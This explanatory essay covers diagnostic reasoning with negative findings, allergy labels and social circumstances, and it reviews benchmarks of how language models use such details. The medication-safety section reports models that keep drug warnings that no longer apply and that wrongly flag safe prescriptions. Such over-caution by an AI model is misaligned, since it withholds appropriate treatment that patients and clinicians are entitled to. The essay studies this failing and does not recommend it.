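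The weight of a "no" also depends on what the doctor asked. *Evaluation of suspected left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review for clinicians, lists two studies of breathlessness on exertion as a clue to weak pumping by the heart's main chamber. In the first, with 259 people, everyone who had the condition had the symptom, and the LR− was 0.06. In the second, with 817 people, only 15% of those with the condition had the symptom, and the LR− was 0.88. If the probability of the condition was 40% before the question, a "no" would lower it to 4% using the first study's result and 37% using the second's. Among people without the condition, 83% had the symptom in the first study and 3% in the second, so the researchers probably used very different thresholds for calling someone breathless. Almost everybody gets breathless on some kind of exertion, so "Do you ever get out of breath?" and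 "Do you get out of breath crossing a room?" are different tests.

### Weak negatives can add up

Positive findings usually change the probability of a diagnosis more than negative ones do. In Sensible Medicine's *Diagnostic Reasoning and the Accuracy of Findings*, Kennedy, Stern and Cifu collected likelihood ratios for symptoms and signs of 67 diagnoses. The ratios came from The Rational Clinical Examination, the JAMA series that includes Wang and colleagues' review.

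| | Finding present (250 ratios) | Finding absent (241 ratios) |
|---|---|---|
| Median ratio | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Changes the odds at least fivefold | 28% | 12% |
| Changes the odds at least tenfold | 12.4% | 5.4% |

If a diagnosis starts at 40% probability, the median positive finding raises it to 69%, and the median negative finding lowers it to 28%. Kennedy, Stern and Cifu conclude that a negative finding should rarely lead a doctor to drop a diagnosis. But the absence of a finding is sometimes more useful than its presence. In children, for example, tenderness in the lower right of the abdomen, probably the best-known sign of appendicitis, has an LR+ of 1.3 and an LR− of 0.45. Even so, no single finding for appendicitis in children has an LR− below 0.28.

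The formulas are symmetric for presence and absence. An LR+ of 5 requires a specificity of at least 80%, and an LR− of 0.2 requires a sensitivity of at least 80%. The imbalance comes from the findings, because many signs of heart failure are rare in people without it, but few occur in nearly everyone who has it. Of the 26 history and examination items in Wang and colleagues' main table, 12 have a specificity of 80% or more, but only breathlessness on exertion has a sensitivity that high.

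An older study, *Physicians' Misunderstanding of Normal Findings* (Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead, 1983), seems to point in the opposite direction. It examined how clinicians managed patients with an acute cough, some of whom had pneumonia on an X-ray. Normal findings helped to predict pneumonia, and the information they gave was unrelated to that from abnormal findings. Yet the clinicians' decisions were linked to the abnormal findings (p < 0.001) but not detectably to the normal ones (p > 0.75). Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead suggest that this is because people find it hard to think about problems that are absent, patients talk mostly about what is wrong with them, and the terminology of epidemiology discourages doctors from noticing useful normal findings.

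Both results can be true because Kennedy, Stern and Cifu looked at findings one at a time and excluded combinations, while a patient usually has many more absent findings than present ones. Three independent negative findings, each with the median likelihood ratio of 0.59, have a combined ratio of 0.21, which is about as informative as one strong negative finding.

Suppose a doctor finds that a breathless patient has no crackles (LR− 0.51), no swollen legs (0.64) and no distended neck veins (0.66). The absence of crackles alone lowers the probability of heart failure from 40% to 25%. If all three findings were independent, together they would lower it to 13%. But the neck vein and leg findings overlap, and if the neck veins add nothing once the doctor has checked the legs, the probability is 18%. Negative findings can be redundant just as positive ones can, so a list of twenty may contain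 only three or four separate pieces of evidence.

Wang and colleagues' review offers weak evidence that emergency doctors also give too little weight to negative findings. The doctors' first overall judgement that heart failure was unlikely had an LR− of 0.45, the same as the single fact that the patient has never had heart failure. A doctor who combined that fact with the other absent findings should have done better. The two figures come from different sets of studies, though, so the comparison is rough.

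Notes also tend to leave out negatives that came up in the conversation. At a medical school in Kansas, 55 third-year students interviewed two actors playing patients, one with abdominal pain and the other with a headache. The students obtained 88% of the pertinent negatives and 87% of the pertinent positives, but they wrote down only 52% of the negatives, compared with 75% of the positives. The two cases included just eight pertinent negatives in total, and more experienced doctors may keep better notes. Still, a model trained on such notes would be learning from a record that lacked nearly half of the important negatives.

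### Denied, normal, copied or never asked

The calculations so far assume that someone checked for the finding, but a medical record often leaves that unclear. "No swelling" may reflect a careful look at both ankles, a question to the patient, or a standard paragraph that the software inserted. The four possibilities below deserve different weights.

| State | What happened | Weight |
|---|---|---|
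| Asked and denied | The doctor asked and the patient said no | The full LR− for that question |
| Examined and normal | The doctor looked, felt or listened and found nothing | The full LR−, if the examiner would have noticed the sign |
| Copied from a template | Software or an earlier note supplied the "no" | Somewhere between the LR− and 1 |
| Never asked | Nobody checked | A ratio of about 1, which leaves the probability where it was |

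The reliability of an "examined and normal" record depends on the examiner's skill. A record of "no third heart sound" from an examiner who cannot hear one is nearly as uninformative as no record at all. *Congestive Heart Failure*, a teaching page on bedside examination, reports kappa values from −0.17 to 0.84 for agreement between examiners listening for this sound. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so at the bottom of the range examiners agreed slightly less often than if they had guessed.

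Template entries mix real checks with automatic text. Suppose a template puts "no breathlessness on exertion" in every note unless the doctor changes it, and doctors ask only half of their patients. Among 100 patients with heart failure, doctors ask 50, and 8 of those report no breathlessness. The other 50 get the entry automatically, so it appears in 58 notes. Among 100 patients without heart failure, 17 of the 50 asked report no breathlessness and another 50 get the automatic entry, so it appears in 67 notes. The likelihood ratio is 58 ÷ 67, or 0.87, instead of 0.48 for a real answer. The entry would lower the probability of heart failure from 40% to 37%, while a real answer would lower it to 24%. Although the template uses the same words as a real answer, it makes one of the better negatives in the history about as uninformative as the missing heart sound.

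A question that nobody asked should normally leave the probability of the disease unchanged. This assumes the reason for not asking was unrelated to the disease, which isn't always true. The doctor who suspected migraine skipped the question about sleep because he expected a yes, so treating the missing answer as a "no" would be worse than ignoring it.

Notes can even contain answers that nobody obtained. The Kansas students recorded a pertinent negative 230 times, but according to the actors' checklists, they had never obtained the information in 23 of those cases. If the checklists are right, the students assumed one in ten of the negatives they recorded, though the actors filled in the checklists from memory and may have made some mistakes.

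### How models read and use a recorded "no"

The simplest error is to turn a negative into a positive. *NSIDDx* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that combines a language model with structured medical knowledge and includes a step that matches phrases from the case to a standard list of medical terms. In 26 cases, the patient had denied a symptom, but this step matched it to a term for something present, and the system then counted it as evidence. For example, a denial of coughing up blood became coughing up blood, and a denial of pain became insensitivity to pain, a rare disorder. "No remarkable family history" became hereditary fructose intolerance. The step matched phrases by similarity of meaning and had no separate place to record whether a finding was present or absent.

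The same system also recorded symptoms as absent when the patient had never been asked about them. In a case of sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, the scoring step received seven absent symptoms, but the patient had explicitly denied only one. The language model had inferred the other six. The absent symptoms counted against the correct diagnosis, which ended up with a score slightly below zero.

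Models that read images as well as text have related trouble. *CXR-ContraBench* (2026) tests whether such models choose an answer that denies a finding when the chest X-ray shows it. The researchers reworded the denial in four ways to check that the problem wasn't limited to "No X". The strongest failures came from MedGemma, Google's open medical model, with "No evidence of X", a phrase radiologists use constantly. *NAST* (2026) tests models on pairs of descriptions that express the same medical fact about the same image with and without negation, such as "no pneumonia" and "aerated lungs". A model that handles the second but not the first has trouble with negation.

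Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, on questions based on clinical guidelines. It answered 56.3% of them correctly overall, but only 31.6% of those whose right answer was "No", a figure that is now out of date. Asked whether dry needling (pushing thin needles into muscles) adds any benefit to physical therapy for chronic neck pain, it answered yes, although the guideline reports no added benefit.

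These questions concern whether treatments work, so they are only indirect evidence about how a model handles symptoms a patient doesn't have. Wang and Chen attribute the errors to double negatives and complicated phrasing. But their basic test gave models the question without the source text, so GPT-4o-mini may have guessed yes because it didn't know the guideline.

They also compared it with GPT-5, released in August 2025, on more than 8,500 questions from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the research on a treatment.

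| Correct answer | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 78% | 76% |
| No | 40% | 65% |
| Not enough evidence | 17% | 37% |

The newer model was no better at recognising treatments that work. It improved only on the other two answers, and it still missed most of the cases in which nobody knows whether the treatment works. Even GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

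None of this measures whether a model uses a patient's negatives to reach a diagnosis. Standard exam questions don't measure it well either. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that picks a diagnosis by counting how often its name appears near the case's findings in a large collection of text. The researchers tried three ways of treating negated findings: leaving them out, counting them as if they were present, and raising a diagnosis's score each time its name appeared without them. All three did about equally well on diagnosis questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, largely because the questions contain so few negatives that a model could ignore them all and still get a high score.

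Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConsultBench*, propose a more direct measure. Clinicians list the negative findings in each case, together with the diagnoses that each one should affect. The score is the share of these pairs for which the model's explanation mentions the negative and uses it correctly:

negative evidence utilisation = pairs used correctly ÷ all relevant pairs

Scoring pairs is a good idea because how much a negative finding matters depends on the diagnosis. But the measure relies on what the model writes, and a model may mention a negative finding that did not influence its answer, or use one without mentioning it.

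Qiao and colleagues don't report individual models' results on this measure, but they do report a broader score for diagnostic reasoning, a quarter of which is for the use of negatives. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, both from November 2025, scored 0.79 and 0.75, while the smaller Qwen3-32B, from April 2025, scored 0.65. A model could score 0.75 with full marks on the other three parts and none for negatives, so these totals are very weak evidence of how well a model uses negatives.

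### Whether models can tell a "no" from a gap

To tell "denied" from "never asked", a model has to judge whether the information it has is complete. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) test this with questions about a phrase that appears nowhere in the text shown, so the right answer depends only on how much the text covers. They built 533 sets of three versions from real documents, some from official drug labels and others from lists of research papers.

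In version A, the text covers everything the question asks about, such as the whole warnings section of a drug label, so the model should answer "no". Version B gives a text that is complete but too narrow, such as a single subsection of the warnings, and version C gives a partial selection, such as some of the titles from a conference. In both, the model should answer "unknown". In a hospital, version A would be a full set of questions about the heart and lungs, version B would be a full set about the heart when the doctor wants to know about the lungs, and version C would be a hurried triage note.

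The table shows how often each model was right, first with a plain question and then after the researchers stated the rule and told the model to reason step by step. The version C results are for paper titles, because the drug-label version included a statement that it was incomplete, which made it an easier test.

| Model | A, drug labels | B, drug labels | C, paper titles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24.7% → 94.8% | 100% → 100% | 73.7% → 66.5% |
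| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.5% → 100% | 41.2% → 100% | 20.3% → 27.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 99.3% → 98.1% | 10.5% → 100% | 0.8% → 3.4% |

Qwen's perfect result on version B with the plain question is misleading, because Qwen answered "unknown" to most of the drug-label questions, including three quarters of those in version A. Gemma answered "no" to nearly everything. Clear instructions fixed both problems on the drug labels. But they hardly helped Claude Haiku or Gemma account for a list of titles being only a selection, and they made Qwen slightly worse at this.

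A larger set of 2,500 artificial pairs showed the same weakness. The two halves of each pair had the same question and facts and differed only in how complete the source was. The models got both halves right in 23% to 48% of pairs when given a plain question, and in 68% to 80% when they were given the rule and reasoned step by step. They did worst on pairs where only the type of source suggested that it was incomplete. In the main test conditions, they recognised these partial sources at most 28% of the time. When Min and colleagues had the models describe the evidence before answering, the models' first mistake was most often in describing how much the evidence covered.

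Patient records are full of sources like that. A triage note doesn't contain a warning that the nurse had time for only two questions, so a reader has to know what triage is like. The three models in this test are small, however, and Claude Haiku 4.5 dates from October 2025, so stronger models may do considerably better.

Larger models do much better when told which rule to use for claims that nobody can prove. *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles whose answers depend on that rule. A medical version might go like this: the breathlessness comes from the heart if it does not come from the lungs, and from the lungs if it does not come from the heart. Is it the heart? One rule accepts a claim if it holds in at least one consistent account of the facts, so the answer is yes. Another accepts only claims that hold in every consistent account, so the heart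 is not established as the cause. A third allows "undetermined" as an answer, and under that rule it is the correct answer here.

The researchers named the rule in each question and checked the answers with logic software. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both from 2026, followed every rule correctly on all 120 puzzles. o4-mini, from April 2025, was nearly perfect except under the third rule, where it scored 81% because it tended to answer "false" when the correct answer was "undetermined". Three open models from 2024 and early 2025 scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the rule. They also changed their answers in more than half of the puzzles when the researchers only reordered the statements.

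Bao and colleagues partly fixed the weakness. Having the open models translate the puzzles into code for a logic program raised their accuracy under the third rule from 49–62% to 74–95%. Fine-tuning on worked solutions raised a small Gemma model's accuracy from 41% to 91%, but the model had learned to handle "undetermined" in only one kind of story. When the researchers presented the same puzzles in an abstract style that the training had not included, it did no better than before fine-tuning.

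A model reading a patient's record has to infer whether a missing symptom means "no" or "unknown", and tests on medical tasks suggest that strong models still struggle with this. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports on 1,000 simulated consultations about headache, some with full histories and others with very little information. Models of this class identify the right diagnosis in 97.5% of cases when the history is complete. As the histories grew sparser, the models did not become more cautious, and they stayed confident even when they were wrong. When a patient has a sudden headache, a question that was never asked might have revealed bleeding around the brain.

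Models that check other models' work have similar trouble noticing what is missing. In AbsenceBench, a 2025 test outside medicine, models compared an original document with an edited copy. They scored 86% to 99.5% at finding added text, on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% when the task was to find deletions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which cites those figures, describes the same problem in models that review AI-written clinical notes. Such a model can catch a false statement about the woman's penicillin allergy more easily than it can notice that the note leaves out whether she had a fever.

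Fine-tuned models can learn to distinguish symptoms that are present, negated or not mentioned if their training labels do. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients*, a 2026 study of patients with implanted nerve stimulators, trained Llama models to sort symptoms in clinical notes into these three classes. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.98 out of 1 for seizures when the researchers weighted the classes by how common they were. Scores were lower when all three classes counted equally, particularly for the smaller models, because the models did worse on symptoms that were present or negated. Most notes don't mention most symptoms, so a model can get a high weighted score by correctly identifying the symptoms that aren't mentioned.

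## Allergies, medicines and social history: relevance depends on the decision

The 68-year-old woman's doctor must decide what is causing her breathlessness, which drugs to give her, and whether she can go home. A detail can matter a great deal for one decision and hardly at all for another, so the table sorts every detail of her case separately for each. Heart failure and pneumonia are both still possible, so she may need an antibiotic as well as a diuretic.

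| Detail | What is wrong? | Which drugs? | Can she go home? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 68 | Some: heart and lung disease are more common | Some: ageing kidneys may need lower doses | Some: recovery may be slower |
| Three days of worsening breathlessness | High: it is the problem to explain | Some: severity affects how fast a drug must work | High: she has stairs to climb |
| Earlier heart failure | High | High: she may already take heart medicines | Some: it could flare up again |
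| No fever | Some: it counts against pneumonia | Some: an antibiotic is less likely to help | Low |
| No third heart sound | Almost none | Almost none | None |
| Penicillin allergy | Almost none | May settle the choice of antibiotic | Almost none |
| Retired teacher | Almost none | None | Almost none |
| Lives alone on a third floor | Almost none | Low | May settle it |

The allergy could rule out the usual antibiotic for pneumonia, but it doesn't affect whether she can manage her stairs. Living alone has little effect on which antibiotic would work, but she may have to stay in hospital because nobody at home would notice if she got worse. Marking either detail "irrelevant" is therefore right for the diagnosis, but wrong for choosing the antibiotic (the allergy) or deciding whether she can go home (living alone).

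A detail that is irrelevant to a decision about one patient can matter for another. *Categorizing Patients in a Forced-Choice Triad Task* (Devantier, Minda and colleagues, 2009) describes a woman with poorly controlled diabetes who ought to have several insulin injections a day. Her arthritis is so severe that she cannot inject herself, and she has little family support, so living alone affects the choice of drug. Sometimes only part of a detail matters. In an example from StatPearls, a patient on chemotherapy for breast cancer comes in with a cough. The doctor can set aside the plan for the cancer but needs to know about the chemotherapy, because it weakens the immune system and makes more infections possible.

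### When a detail can change the decision

A detail matters for a decision if learning it could change the best action. How much it matters depends on how likely that is and how much harm the wrong action would do.

For a choice between treating and not treating, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, start from a standard formula:

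treatment threshold = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease at which the expected harm of treating a patient without the disease equals the expected benefit of treating a patient who has it. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above this threshold.

Suppose a diuretic helps a patient who has heart failure four times as much as it harms a patient who doesn't. The threshold for giving it is then a heart failure probability of 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. The woman's probability starts at 40%, and the missing third heart sound lowers it to 37%, so she should get the diuretic either way. Her earlier heart failure is much stronger evidence and raises the probability from 40% to between 64% and 79%, but it doesn't change the decision. A normal BNP would change it, because it would lower the probability from 40% to 7%.

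The penicillin allergy hardly changes the probability of heart failure or pneumonia. But suppose the woman has pneumonia, and the doctor must choose between penicillin and a second-choice antibiotic. In this invented example, the second choice causes every patient 1 unit of harm because it works slightly less well and has more side effects. A severe allergic reaction to penicillin causes 500 units.

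| | Chance of a severe reaction | Expected harm from penicillin | Harm from the second choice | Better drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allergy on record | 0.01% | 0.05 | 1 | Penicillin |
| Allergy on record | 1% | 5 | 1 | Second choice |

Switching drugs is worthwhile if the chance of a severe reaction is above 1 in 500. Patients with this recorded allergy have a 1 in 100 chance, so the record should change the prescription, even though nearly all of them would have had no severe reaction.

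### Why a penicillin allergy label should prompt a question

Always obeying the label also does harm. Petrak, Shankaran and colleagues (2023), in *Successful Inpatient Penicillin Delabeling in Minimal and Low Risk Penicillin Allergic Patients*, report that 10% of American adults say they are allergic to penicillin, although serious reactions are rare. They list the label's risks as fewer first-choice treatments, more resistant bacteria, drug side effects, infected surgical wounds and death. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which describes a large dataset drawn from hospital discharge notes, adds infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that can multiply when antibiotics kill other gut bacteria. Some of these links may exist because people with the label were already sicker, but the broader antibiotics they receive are also a plausible cause.

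Over 90% of penicillin allergy labels are wrong, according to *Direct provocation test for penicillin allergy delabelling* (Sugrue, McKee and Sutherland, 2023). The paper also reviews 46 hospital tests in which patients with a recorded penicillin allergy took the drug under supervision. One patient had a delayed reaction, and none had anaphylaxis, a sudden and life-threatening allergic reaction. However, the doctors had selected low-risk patients, using a score based on how recent and severe the original reaction was and whether it needed treatment. The results support testing such patients, but they don't show that doctors can safely ignore every label.

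The share of allergy labels that hospitals remove varies widely. The systematic review *Effectiveness, barriers, and facilitating factors of strategies for active delabeling of patients* includes studies in which doctors removed the label from 83% of 488 Australian patients, 84% of 91 Spanish patients and 34% of 154 American patients. The Australian study included only people whose recorded reaction was a predictable side effect of the drug, such as an upset stomach, which isn't an allergy.

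The American patients were veterans in a project called *Rising to the Challenge*. Doctors removed 26 labels without a test, 23 after a dose of amoxicillin (a type of penicillin), and 4 after referring the patient to an allergist. Nobody reacted to the doses given in hospital. Some patients with low-risk histories never had the test, so the 34% of labels removed doesn't measure how many were false.

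Sometimes the label is right. In *PEN-DEL*, a project with 87 older hospital patients, doctors considered 34 suitable and removed the label from 24, including 10 based on their history alone. One patient developed an extensive itchy rash about a week after the test dose, so the doctors restored the label.

The breathless woman's penicillin allergy label dates from childhood, so her doctor should ask what happened, whether she needed treatment, and whether she has taken penicillin since. To see how much these questions help, suppose that 100 of 10,000 patients with the label would react severely to penicillin. Suppose also that the questions identify 8,000 low-risk patients, of whom only 4 would react severely. The units of harm are the same as before.

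| What the doctor does | Patients given penicillin | Severe reactions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys every label | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Ignores every label | 10,000 | 100 | 50,000 |
| Asks, then gives penicillin to low-risk patients | 8,000 | 4 | 4,000 |

The order of the first two rows depends on how bad a severe reaction is. If it counted as 50 units of harm instead of 500, ignoring the labels would cause 5,000 units and obeying them 10,000. Asking would still cause the least harm, at 2,200. Supervised test doses should reduce the harm further, because staff can treat a reaction at once.

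### The social facts that doctors miss

Doctors can recognise when a patient's circumstances should change the treatment, at least when a task draws attention to them. Devantier and colleagues showed 11 endocrinologists (specialists in hormone diseases), 8 junior doctors and 15 medical students sets of three patients with diabetes, and asked which two belonged together. In one set, two patients were older women who had had diabetes for a similar time. Another pair had less in common on the surface, but neither patient could safely inject insulin, because one was blind and the other had arthritis. On questions like this, the specialists chose the pair with the same treatment problem 58% of the time, the junior doctors 60% and the students 28%. The groups were very small, and only 7% of the invited specialists finished the task.

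In ordinary visits, doctors often miss such facts. For *Contextual errors and failures in individualizing patient care* (2010), Weiner, Schwartz and Weaver sent actors posing as patients to more than 100 experienced internists, who did not know which patients were actors. The actors made nearly 400 visits using four scripts. Some versions of the scripts were straightforward, while others included a medical complication, a social one, or both.

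| Type of visit | Plans without an error |
|---|---|
| Straightforward | 73% |
| A social fact should change the plan | 22% |
| A social fact and a medical complication should both change it | 9% |

In 78% of the visits where only a social fact should have changed the plan, the doctor's plan contained an error. Some of those errors had other causes, since 27% of the straightforward visits also ended with a flawed plan. But the gap is large, and the doctors also followed up fewer social clues than medical ones. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) reports that internists who overlooked social clues ordered more unnecessary tests and treatments, at a median extra cost of $231 per visit.

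Actors follow scripts, so the same group then studied real patients. In *Patient-Centered Decision Making and Health Care Outcomes* (2013), Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues had patients at two veterans' clinics carry hidden recorders into appointments with junior doctors who had agreed to take part. The researchers found 548 signs that something in a patient's life was interfering with care, such as missed appointments or worsening diabetes. The doctors asked about only 32% of these signs. They asked about 47% of the cases in which patients weren't taking their medicines, but only 17% of the missed appointments.

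The recordings revealed 208 underlying problems, such as a new night shift or pills that the patient couldn't afford. The doctors adapted the plan to account for 59% of them. Where the researchers could follow up the outcome, the original problem improved in 71% of cases with an adapted plan and 46% of the others. Adapting the plan may not have caused the difference, because some problems may have been easier both to plan around and to solve. The researchers counted only problems that came up in conversation, so they probably underestimated how many the doctors missed.

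Feedback improved some habits more than others. Schwartz and colleagues sent actors playing patients to 59 doctors and nurse practitioners in New Jersey, told the clinicians how they had done, and then sent more actors. Proper advice on quitting smoking rose from 24% of visits to 58%. But the share of visits in which clinicians found out why a patient with diabetes wasn't taking their medicine barely changed, from 59% to 60%.

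A model trained to copy the internists in the actor study would learn to overlook the woman's third-floor flat along with them.

### How models handle allergies and drug warnings

Models sometimes recommend a drug that the patient's record clearly rules out. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 1,547 questions about real hospital prescriptions. They created tempting wrong options by dropping one step from the reasoning behind the right one. For example, a patient with pneumonia, kidney failure and a penicillin allergy should get levofloxacin, but amoxicillin with clavulanate looks reasonable to anyone who overlooks the allergy.

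GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a recorded heparin allergy. Repeating the allergy list at the end of the prompt corrected 85% of such errors. In most of these cases, the models could evidently identify which drugs to avoid but had failed to use allergy information from earlier in a long record.

A model can notice a relevant fact and still give it the wrong weight. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, tested 28 models on pairs of cases in which one changed fact decides whether a drug warning applies. Under one rule, older adults should take less tramadol, a painkiller, if their kidneys clear less than 30 ml of blood a minute. A 73-year-old man whose kidneys clear 52 ml doesn't need the lower dose. The medical model Lingshu-32B reached this conclusion, but then went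 back to a general caution about tramadol and kidney disease and gave the wrong answer.

| Model | Correct when the warning applies | Correct when it does not | Correct on both cases in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Average of all 28 | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |

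Twenty-five of the 28 models were worse at withdrawing a warning than at giving one. They mentioned the changed fact in 86% of their wrong answers to cases where the warning no longer applied, so they usually hadn't overlooked it. MedGemma did much better than the general Gemma model of the same size, but it too gave warnings far more reliably than it withdrew them. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such imbalance, so the problem isn't unavoidable in language models, but Gemini still got both cases right in fewer than half of the pairs.

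Training can make models use patient details, but it may also make them too cautious. *MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,001 artificial cases in which the same prescription can be safe for one patient and unsafe for another. Ibuprofen, for instance, is fine for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone with damaged kidneys. Before training, removing the patient's details hardly changed the models' answers. After fine-tuning on cases that included those details, Qwen3-8B wrongly flagged 16% of safe prescriptions, down from 48%, and still caught 97% of unsafe ones.

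Even after fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B scored only 43.7 out of 100 on allergies, on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. Reinforcement learning with the heaviest penalty for missing an unsafe prescription raised the score to 68.7. The same method raised the false alarm rate of a smaller model, ShieldGemma-2B, from 15% to 40%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous prescription than to block a safe one.

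The tests conflict on what a penicillin allergy implies. Khosravi and colleagues give cephalosporins, a related group of antibiotics, as an example of drugs that the allergy makes risky. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of how well models check medical reasoning, includes an example in which avoiding the cephalosporin cephalexin because of a penicillin allergy counts as a mistake. Neither answer suits every patient, because the risk depends on how severe the reaction was and whether the drug that caused it has a similar chemical side chain to the new one.

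### How models handle social facts

In *Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026), a model with access to patients' records sometimes gave advice on care or diet that ignored documented homelessness, lack of food or money problems. Some of its recommendations also did not account for the fact that the patient's allergy history was missing.

In other cases, a social fact influences a decision for which it is poor evidence. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* analysed 136,000 answers from ten models about patients with digestive problems. Describing a patient as having a low income raised by about 50% the odds that a model recommended a mental health assessment. A low income is a good reason to check whether a patient can afford a treatment, but it is weak evidence that a bowel complaint is psychological.

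Because irrelevant social remarks can mislead models, some researchers remove them first. One method in *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) has a model extract the medical facts from a patient's account and drop any mention of cost, missed work, trouble reaching care or relatives who insisted on a visit. This could help with diagnosis. But if the breathless woman had stopped taking her heart medicines because she couldn't afford them, this method would remove the reason, which the doctor planning her return home would need to know.

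### Whether models can weigh unequal errors

A model that uses every relevant fact still has to weigh missed cases against false alarms. Liu and colleagues tested this with four open models from 2024, two versions of Qwen-2.5 and two of Llama-3.1. The models used short descriptions of 768 women to classify each woman's risk of developing diabetes as high or low. The prompt stated how bad it was to miss a future case relative to raising a false alarm. The researchers used 11 ratios, from 20:1 to 1:20, and three wordings.

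If missing a case is 20 times worse than a false alarm, a model should answer "high" whenever the risk is above 1 ÷ 21, or about 5%. If a false alarm is 20 times worse, it should answer "high" only when the risk is above about 95%. The model should therefore answer "high" more often as missed cases become worse relative to false alarms.

When the researchers described one error as 20 times as bad as the other, rather than twice as bad, the answers moved in the right direction for both errors in only 2 of the 12 combinations of model and wording. Those two combinations were the larger models with the original wording, and both models failed when the researchers rephrased it. In most of the other combinations, a bigger number moved the answers in the same direction regardless of which error it described.

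The researchers could use the models' internal calculations to predict who would develop diabetes about as well as standard statistical methods do, and to tell which error the prompt had described as worse. The models had both pieces of information but didn't reliably combine them.

A model still trades misses against false alarms when it isn't told how serious each would be. Without that information, Llama-3.1-70B answered "high" for 93% of the women who developed diabetes and 53% of those who did not, a trade-off that nobody had chosen.

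These models are old and had to answer without reasoning first, so current ones may do better. But a doctor using one of these older models could not count on getting better advice about the woman's antibiotic by telling it that a severe reaction would be 500 times worse than taking the second-choice drug.

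## How accurate and consistent doctors' judgements of relevance are

A model that learns relevance from doctors will learn their mistakes too. Researchers have looked for these mistakes by comparing the weight doctors give each patient detail with its measured weight, and doctors' decisions with what later happened to their patients. They have found large errors, though some may come from the measurements rather than the doctors.

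### Doctors' weights and measured weights

In the Tehran survey, Soltani and colleagues described a breathless emergency patient and gave doctors a grid of 18 findings: seven from the history, six from the examination and five from the chest X-ray. For each of the 153 possible pairs, the doctors marked which finding counted for more in diagnosing heart failure. A finding's score was the number of times a doctor chose it, averaged over the 75 doctors who returned the form.

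For the measured values, Soltani and colleagues combined each finding's two likelihood ratios into one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = LR+ ÷ LR−

Dividing 5.8 by 0.45 gives 12.9, so the odds of heart failure are about 13 times as high in patients who have had it before as in patients who haven't.

A diagnostic odds ratio is convenient for ranking findings, but it doesn't show separately how much a finding's presence and its absence change the probability of disease. A third heart sound has a ratio of 12.5, almost the same as that of a history of heart failure. Yet the absence of a third heart sound barely changes the probability of heart failure, whereas the absence of a history of heart failure lowers a 40% probability to 23%.

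| Finding | Diagnostic odds ratio | Measured rank | Doctors' rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congested lung veins (X-ray) | 25.0 | 1 | 4 |
| Earlier heart failure (history) | 12.9 | 3 | 13 |
| Third heart sound (examination) | 12.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Fluid in the air sacs (X-ray) | 6.3 | 8 | 1 |
| Past heart attack (history) | 4.5 | 10 | 17 |
| Swollen legs (examination) | 3.6 | 13 | 5 |
| Swelling (history) | 3.3 | 15 | 16 |

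Across all 18 findings, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 (p = 0.005), where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Much of that agreement comes from the doctors giving X-ray findings the top four places and ranking no history finding higher than 11th. X-ray findings do tend to be stronger evidence for heart failure, so the doctors were broadly right, but this doesn't help anyone decide which parts of a history matter. Within the categories, the correlations were only 0.18 for history, 0.34 for examination and 0.22 for X-rays, and none was significant.

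Seven findings are too few for these weak correlations to show that doctors weigh a history badly. To be significant, a correlation has to reach about 0.75 with seven findings, 0.81 with six, and 0.88 with five. Even if the doctors had ranked the history findings as well as they ranked the whole list, the result would not have been significant. A measured correlation of 0.18 across seven findings is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.8.

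The doctors ranked swollen legs 5th as an examination sign but 16th as part of the history, although the two have nearly the same diagnostic odds ratio. They seem to have trusted what a doctor sees much more than what a patient reports. They also ranked earlier heart failure 13th, although its measured value puts it 3rd. Part of that gap may come from the 2005 figures. Long and colleagues' ratio for earlier heart failure is lower, but it is still higher than their ratios for crackles and swollen legs, which the doctors ranked 6th and 5th.

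Experience made little difference to how doctors weighted the history findings. Soltani and colleagues compared 36 doctors with more than six years of clinical experience and 39 with less, and the two groups' weights had a correlation of 0.94. All 75 were specialists, so the less experienced group were not beginners. Still, the result shows that doctors can agree closely on weights that don't match the measured ones. A researcher who checked these labels of relevance only by asking a second doctor would have found them very reliable.

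Soltani and colleagues handed out 200 questionnaires, and only 37.5% of the doctors replied. Doctors willing to fill in a large grid at a heart failure symposium may know more about the disease than other doctors, or may have more patience.

### Probabilities before and after a test

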